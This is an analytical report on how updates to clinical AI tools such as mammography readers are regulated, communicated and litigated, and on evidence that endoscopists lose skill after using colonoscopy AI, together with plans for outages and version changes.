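Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, suppliers of most diagnostic software must tell their notified body about substantial changes they plan to make, and the notified body decides whether the changes need further assessment. The Regulation also requires a new device identifier if a software change affects performance, safety or the interpretation of data, and gives a modified algorithm as an example. An update like Transpara's move from version 1.7 to 2.1 would therefore need one. A bug fix or security patch needs only a change to the part of the identifier that tracks individual releases.

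The instructions for use must describe the device's performance and show when the supplier last revised them. Suppliers must also collect evidence on how the device performs in use, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died. A supplier must send users a field safety notice if it acts to prevent serious harm, for example by correcting a dangerous fault, but not for an ordinary upgrade. A new version that detects more cancers overall but misses some that the old one caught would normally count as an improvement, so radiologists might have to read the revised instructions to find the difference.

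The AI Act will add to these duties when it starts to apply to medical devices in August 2028. Instructions will have to describe the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and any changes the supplier planned at the first assessment. As with the FDA's plans, such changes won't require a new assessment. Hospitals will have to monitor the system, tell the supplier about risks they find and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A breast cancer may be found two years after a screening examination, and by then a hospital that kept its logs for only six months might be unable to show which version had scored the images.

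Great Britain strengthened its monitoring rules in June 2025. Suppliers must now follow a plan for monitoring their devices, report serious incidents within 15 days and send safety notices when they correct a dangerous fault. In England, the health service's safety standard DCB0160 requires organisations that introduce health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and review the risks when the software changes. Unlike device law, the standard makes someone inside the hospital responsible for considering how an update could affect the software's users, but the hospital still decides whether to tell radiologists about the update.

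American hospitals get similar advice but are less obliged to follow it. In guidance published in September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, asked hospitals to oversee and monitor their AI tools, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. Both the guidance and the Joint Commission's newer certification are voluntary, so a hospital can keep its accreditation without telling anyone about an update.

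### Version numbers, update cards and notices

The easiest remedy is to show the version number and the date of the last change beside every result. A radiologist who sees "2.1" where "1.7" used to be knows to be careful, but doesn't know what to watch for. The number is more useful later, if a hospital investigates a complaint and needs to know which version produced the advice. For a language-model assistant, the date matters more, because the company can change the service without changing the model's name.

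Hatherley proposes that developers also send an "update card" after each change. It would list new accuracy figures, changes in the mix of patients in the training data, and new limitations or biases. Doctors could also learn from it whether the tool had started to diagnose a condition more readily than before. With an update card, readers would not have to work out what is new from the model card, which describes the current version.

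The example below uses Larsen and colleagues' results to show what a hospital could send its radiologists. ScreenPoint Medical did not write it.

| Transpara 2.1 replaces version 1.7 on Monday | |
|---|---|
| More cancers score 10 | Of cancers that radiologists found at screening, 93.5% scored 10, up from 87.1%. |
| More false alarms on suspicious-looking images | Of women recalled who did not have cancer, 31.4% scored 10, up from 25.2%. |
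| No overall gain on interval cancers | 89 of 200 scored 10, compared with 90 before. 23 rose to 10 and 24 fell below it. |
| What to do | Do not treat a score of 1 to 7 as protection against cancers that are hard to see. 67 of the 200 interval cancers scored this low, up from 61. |
| How we know | Both versions ran on 117,709 past examinations from two Norwegian centres with one make of machine. Results on our machines may differ. |
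| Surprising score? | Tell the breast imaging safety lead. Give the version and date. |

A radiologist could read this in about a minute. It leaves out the AUC, which rose clearly but wouldn't help anyone decide how to respond to a score of 7. It includes the interval cancers that moved in each direction, because the totals alone would not show them.

The notice also illustrates Hatherley's main doubt about update cards, that they are too general. A radiologist learns that 24 cancers lost their top score, but not what those cancers looked like or whether the image on the screen is similar. The supplier could attach the 24 images. If most of them showed the same kind of tissue, the supplier could name it in the notice, and radiologists would have a rule to apply. If the images had nothing in common that a person could recognise, radiologists could not learn from any notice which scores to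 distrust.

Hatherley also doubts that update cards would work for tools that change often, since a developer could hardly write a useful card every other day. Even if each tool changed only four times a year, a hospital with 40 tools would receive 160 notices a year, or about three a week. Busy clinicians might stop reading them, and Hatherley warns that the extra mental work could do more harm than good.

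### Explaining why two versions disagree

Hatherley's other proposal is a "bi-factual" explanation, which compares two things that really happened. A doctor could ask why the current version diagnosed pneumonia in one patient when the previous version diagnosed heart failure in another patient with the same symptoms and history. Most existing explanation tools describe how one version works, not how it differs from the last. Someone refused a loan, for example, might get a counterfactual explanation that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have changed the decision.

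Unlike update cards, these explanations can deal with the individual patient. But like other explanations added to a model after training, they would only approximate its reasoning. Hatherley cites research in which such methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. A convincing explanation might lead a doctor to accept the new diagnosis when the old one was right. The Michigan experiment with heatmaps gives little reason to expect clinicians to recognize a bad explanation.

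A simpler option would be to run both versions for a few weeks and show clinicians where the results differ. A radiologist who saw that the old version scored an image 10 and the new one 7 would have a reason to look again, without needing to know why the score changed. Someone would have to pay to run both versions, and the supplier would have to keep the old one available.

### Do clinicians read notices?

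No published study appears to have tested whether clinicians read notices about AI updates and change their behaviour. ONC's observation that clinicians rarely opened model cards is only partly relevant, because they have to look for a card in the record software, while a notice appears in their inbox or on their screen.

Research on drug warnings suggests that notices about changes to AI tools would have mixed results. Dusetzina and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors*, reviewed 49 studies. Some warnings had quick and strong effects on prescribing, but many had a delayed effect or none. A doctor can act on a drug warning by prescribing something else. After a notice about an image reader, radiologists would have to adjust how much weight they give a score, which is harder to do and to measure.

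Two experiments described earlier suggest that where a warning appears affects how well it works. A general warning about a melanoma tool had inconsistent effects on members of the public, but physicians did better when they saw a traffic light beside each of ChatGPT's recommendations. A short message on the affected results, such as "version 2.1 scores dense breasts differently", might therefore work better than an email sent the week before the update. Neither experiment involved an update, so this is a guess.

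### When advice changes and nobody says so

Suppose a radiologist has used an AI tool to read mammograms for two years and has learned to take a second look at any mammogram it scores 10. The supplier installs a new version overnight without telling the hospital. The new version gives a 6 to a mammogram that the old one would have scored 10. The radiologist clears it, and 14 months later the patient finds out that she has cancer.

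American and English courts would compare the radiologist with a reasonably competent colleague in the same position. Not knowing about a silent update would count in the radiologist's favour, since a colleague wouldn't have known either. But neither that nor the low score would excuse missing a tumour that a competent radiologist would have seen without any help.

If the hospital had sent a notice, however, the patient's lawyers could argue that the radiologist should have read it and been more careful. A notice can therefore move legal risk onto clinicians even if they don't use it, in which case it doesn't protect patients.

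Many clinicians already expect to carry that risk. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) warn in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* that doctors could become "liability sinks", absorbing the blame for decisions made by developers and hospitals. Their team had British clinicians hold simulated consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean section, with advice from a mock AI tool. Both groups agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Their belief is not a court ruling, and it may be too pessimistic where nobody told the clinician about a change, but it could still make clinicians more reluctant to use these tools.

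The hospital may be liable for its employees' mistakes, although many American radiologists are not hospital employees. It can also be liable for its own failures, such as not maintaining equipment or not training staff. If the supplier had sent release notes and the hospital's IT department had filed them unread, the hospital would have a much weaker defense than the radiologist.

The supplier could be sued for failing to warn users. In the United States, drug and device companies can usually meet their duty to warn patients by adequately warning doctors. A supplier that told nobody could hardly rely on this rule, and if one that told only the hospital tried to, the outcome would be hard to predict. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a class III device blocks many claims under state law, but suppliers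 of class II devices, which include most image readers, have less protection.

Proving that the update caused the harm may be the hardest part for the patient. She would need someone to run the old version on her mammogram, which may be impossible if the supplier has retired it. Even if the old version gave a 10, she would still have to show that this radiologist would have recalled her, because radiologists dismiss most such flags. Most interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram, so a second look would often have changed nothing.

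### Cases and mock juries

Few reported court decisions concern clinical AI, and none appears to concern an unannounced update. The closest cases involve ordinary software faults. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2009), an appeals court in Washington state upheld damages, including punitive damages, against the maker of a heart monitor after a software fault led a catheter to burn a patient's heart. The company had known about the fault and had not recalled the monitors. The case shows that a manufacturer can have to pay large damages if it stays silent about a known danger. It is less useful for predicting how a court would treat an update that improves a tool overall but makes it worse for some patients.

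Experiments with mock jurors show how the public might judge the clinician. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors more favourably if they had given standard treatment. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants also judged doctors who followed the advice more reasonable than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual treatment, following the advice made little difference.

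*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) presented participants with a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 73% of participants sided with the patient if the AI had flagged it, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. When the AI had flagged it, fewer sided with the patient if they learned how often the tool raised false flags. An unannounced update could therefore mislead a jury as well as a clinician, because lawyers might quote the error rate of a different version.

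Participants in both experiments read short descriptions online, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. Neither experiment involved a tool that had changed.

### The new European liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that suppliers put on the market after 9 December 2026. It states that software, including AI systems, is a product, which the 1985 directive it replaces left unclear. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless.

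Under the old rules, a supplier could escape liability by showing that the defect probably wasn't there when it sold the product. The new directive removes this defence if the defect was caused by a software update under the supplier's control, or by the supplier's failure to provide an update that the product needed to stay safe. A supplier therefore can't avoid the risk of liability just by leaving an old version alone while scanners and patients change. But releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective.

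The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the supplier to disclose relevant documents, and must presume that the product was defective if the supplier refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. These presumptions could help the woman in the example, though the supplier could try to rebut them.

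It is uncertain whether a silent update makes a tool defective. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take the product's instructions into account. A patient could argue that a tool is defective if its scores change meaning without warning. The supplier could reply that the new version is safer for patients as a whole.

Tools already on the market stay under the old rules unless a later update substantially modifies them, so two women harmed by the same product could have different rights. Because the directive covers products and not medical services, claims against the radiologist or hospital will still depend on national law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to bring.

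### Should suppliers have to announce every change?

The best argument for a strict duty to disclose changes is that often only the supplier knows that anything has changed. A hospital can't compare two versions, warn its staff or watch the flag rate more closely if it doesn't know there is a new version. Writing down what changed takes little work compared with developing the update. A dated record would also help patients, clinicians and courts find out which version caused an error.

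Opponents can point to notice fatigue and delay. If suppliers had to test and explain each change before releasing it, they might take longer to fix dangerous faults. They might also save up small changes and release them together, which would mean fewer notices but larger disruptions. And if the rule were badly written, a supplier worried about lawsuits could satisfy it with a long document that lists everything without highlighting what matters.

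These are good reasons not to send every notice to every clinician, but they don't justify withholding information from hospitals. A rule could require suppliers to tell the hospital about all changes, but let them release urgent fixes first and explain them a few days later. Clinicians would hear only about changes that should affect how they use the tool.

Someone would have to decide which changes those are, and suppliers have a reason to call a change minor. A test based on average accuracy would also let too many changes through, as it would have with the emergency patients in Siddappa and colleagues' simulation. Counting changed answers would be safer. A supplier could run both versions on a hospital's last 5,000 examinations and report how many results crossed the threshold in each direction, for each machine and group of patients. Nobody would need to know which patients had cancer,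 so the hospital could have the figures before the new version went live.

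## Can clinicians cope if a tool gets worse or is withdrawn?

Telling clinicians about a change helps only if they can still do the work themselves. A radiologist needs to be able to read mammograms well without the tool, both to recognise a wrong score and to keep working when the tool is down. That ability may fade if software does part of the job every day. The most direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera.

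### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, the doctor, called an endoscopist, looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the live video. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The tool then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with those from the three months after. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

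The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the tool arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Differences in patients' age and sex did not explain the drop. In the later months, the rate with the tool on was 25.3%. A comparison within those months alone would suggest that the tool raised detection by 3 points, although the same doctors had a higher rate before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomized trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way.

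The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, noted that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, which might have left doctors tired or rushed. But these were diagnostic colonoscopies, which increased mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and freed up time, so total workload may have risen much less. A change in the patients is harder to rule out, since the centres took more people from their waiting lists and the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases.

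The drop was also very uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. By these figures, the women account for about two-thirds of the lost detections. Their starting rate was unusually high, so part of their fall could be a return to normal after a few months of results that were high by chance.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this explanation, in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI. An endoscopist who has started waiting for the tool to mark something could probably correct that habit faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

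### Later studies found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before, during and after their use of an AI tool. It counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian and Polish rates in the table are not directly comparable.

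| Endoscopists | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The improvement that the less experienced doctors seem to have partly kept mostly reflects which of them performed the later colonoscopies. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase, while two with above-average rates did more than half. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group's rate would still have risen to about 36%.

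Among the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. The trial was too small to show whether there was a change. By the standard formula, reliably detecting a 5-point change would take nearly 1,400 colonoscopies per phase in each group, but the experienced group performed about 1,050.

The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, much like clinicians whose tool suddenly fails. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, as they would if a supplier withdrew it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. But a dip in the first few days might not show in their averages, and the experienced doctors may never have relied on the tool much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

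A Japanese hospital had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies and found no decline in unaided detection. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve for other reasons over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill.

A steady detection rate may also hide a change in how many cancers and advanced growths doctors find. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that the Japanese doctors found more invasive cancers without AI, and suggested that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts as 31 without AI and 16 with it. Okumura and colleagues replied that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much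 difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, though there were too few to rule out a moderate decline.

Evidence from other fields is less direct. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers became worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. That is an effect on attention, and it doesn't show that they had lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* classifies skill loss from medical AI as a "signal", its term for a finding that comes from a single study or from a study design that leaves other explanations possible.

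### Losing a skill and never learning it

An experienced doctor who loses a skill may recover it with practice, but a trainee who has always worked with AI may never have learned it. A before-and-after study can't show this because the trainee has no earlier period of working without AI to compare against.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is the only study here that followed doctors trained with AI into unaided practice. It compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%, the opposite of what critics fear. The AI-trained doctors also seemed to take longer over the examination, perhaps because they had learned to look carefully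 from the tool's frequent prompts.

With three doctors in each group and no random assignment, one unusually good endoscopist could account for much of the difference. The analysis treated the 6,000 patients as independent, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

AI can also hide how well a trainee works alone. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, five trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of 33 colonoscopies with AI and 27.2% of 81 without it. A supervisor who saw only the assisted examinations would have greatly overestimated how well the trainees worked alone, though the difference doesn't show that AI had held back their learning. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports a similar warning from a journal editorial, that AI could act as a crutch for trainees and hide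 a gap in their skills until someone takes the AI away.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy expects doctors to have basic competence before they use AI. Its guidance, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues), makes no recommendation on when trainees should start using AI, because there is too little evidence.

### Practising and checking without the tool

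In a letter responding to the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. Another letter in the same debate recommends this for trainees. Neither letter reports a test of the idea.

The Polish results give some reason to doubt that unaided practice would be enough. After the tool arrived, doctors still did 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it, far more practice than most hospitals would schedule, yet the detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, doctors may also need feedback, for example from a colleague who reviews the video and points out what they missed.

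Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. Mori and colleagues recommend measuring performance before, during and after a tool's introduction, and considering withdrawing the tool if it does harm. This advice rests on expert opinion and would be hard to apply to individuals. To detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one endoscopist, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the change and 820 from after. The Polish study averaged 76 per doctor across both periods.

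Clinicians could also form their own judgement before seeing the tool's, which gives them unaided practice on every case. *Augmentation or erosion?* includes this in its description of well-calibrated reliance, but as a concept rather than a tested remedy. In the experiments with dermatologists and radiographers, which used this order, some participants still abandoned correct answers. Radiologists using Mia in Scotland worked in a similar order, but an endoscopist can't do this with a tool that marks the live video.

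### When the tool is unavailable

Catherine Menon, a computer scientist also quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned that clinicians who are used to AI might do worse than they did before they had it if a cyber-attack or IT failure suddenly cut off their access. A supplier or government can also withdraw a tool at short notice, as happened with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

If a hospital has given some of its work to a tool, it needs enough staff, as well as skilled staff, to cope with an outage. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. If a screening programme set its staffing for that lower workload and then lost the tool, its radiologists would have about 79% more reading to do.

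A plan for outages has to cover staffing and set out which work can wait. Mammograms can usually wait a few days, but patients who may have sepsis can't. The plan also needs to make the failure visible. With a "not analysed" message, radiologists in Scotland would have known when a case had no flag because the AI tool Mia had never received the images.

### Moving from one version to the next

Shadow running can find obvious faults before a switch, but clinicians still have to adjust to the new version. While they adjust, a hospital could protect patients by having a second radiologist read examinations that normally get only one reading. This would be expensive, because with the newer version of Transpara, the second radiologist would read roughly a thousand low-scoring examinations for every cancer among them. It would cost much less to run both versions and give a second reading only to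 examinations that the old version flags and the new one doesn't.

Those examinations could also help with retraining. A supplier could collect past cases on which the versions differed and the diagnosis is now known, and radiologists could work through them, seeing the correct diagnosis immediately after each one. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from the experiments by Jones and Bansal, in which students and online workers learned from prompt feedback. The training set would need to include the new version's improvements as well as its new errors, or radiologists could learn to trust it too little.

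A hospital could also go back to the old version if the supplier still supports it. This works best soon after the update. In the earlier 1,000-case example, restoring the old version at once would bring the clinician's total back from 855 correct cases to 890. If the hospital waited until the clinician had learned to follow the new version on every case, the clinician would also follow the old one on every case and get only 800 right. The hospital would need to warn staff about the return to the old version as much as about the update.

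Going back doesn't help when the cause lies outside the tool, as with the X-ray machine upgrades in Scotland.

### Can some skills safely lapse?

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that a decline in one unaided skill isn't necessarily harmful. They say that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and focus on other parts. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the use of calculators and autopilot. For example, an endoscopist who spends less effort searching each frame for polyps could concentrate on examining the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They think skill reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent, degraded or misleading.

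This argument is reasonable for some tasks. Few doctors try to memorise every drug interaction, because software can check them and a pharmacist can look them up if the software fails. But the argument holds only if the tool stays as accurate as it was when people stopped practising and is available when they need it. A calculator meets both conditions. Mia did not stay as accurate, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice.

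The argument also depends on clinicians using the freed attention well. There was no sign of this in the Polish study, where endoscopists found adenomas in fewer patients when using the tool than they had before it was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison with autopilot is also questionable. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

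Clinicians can more safely give up a skill if people would quickly notice the tool failing and someone else could take over. Finding faint tumours on mammograms meets neither condition well. A missed cancer may take two years to become apparent, and if every radiologist in a programme has trained with the same tool, there may be nobody left who learned to read mammograms without it.
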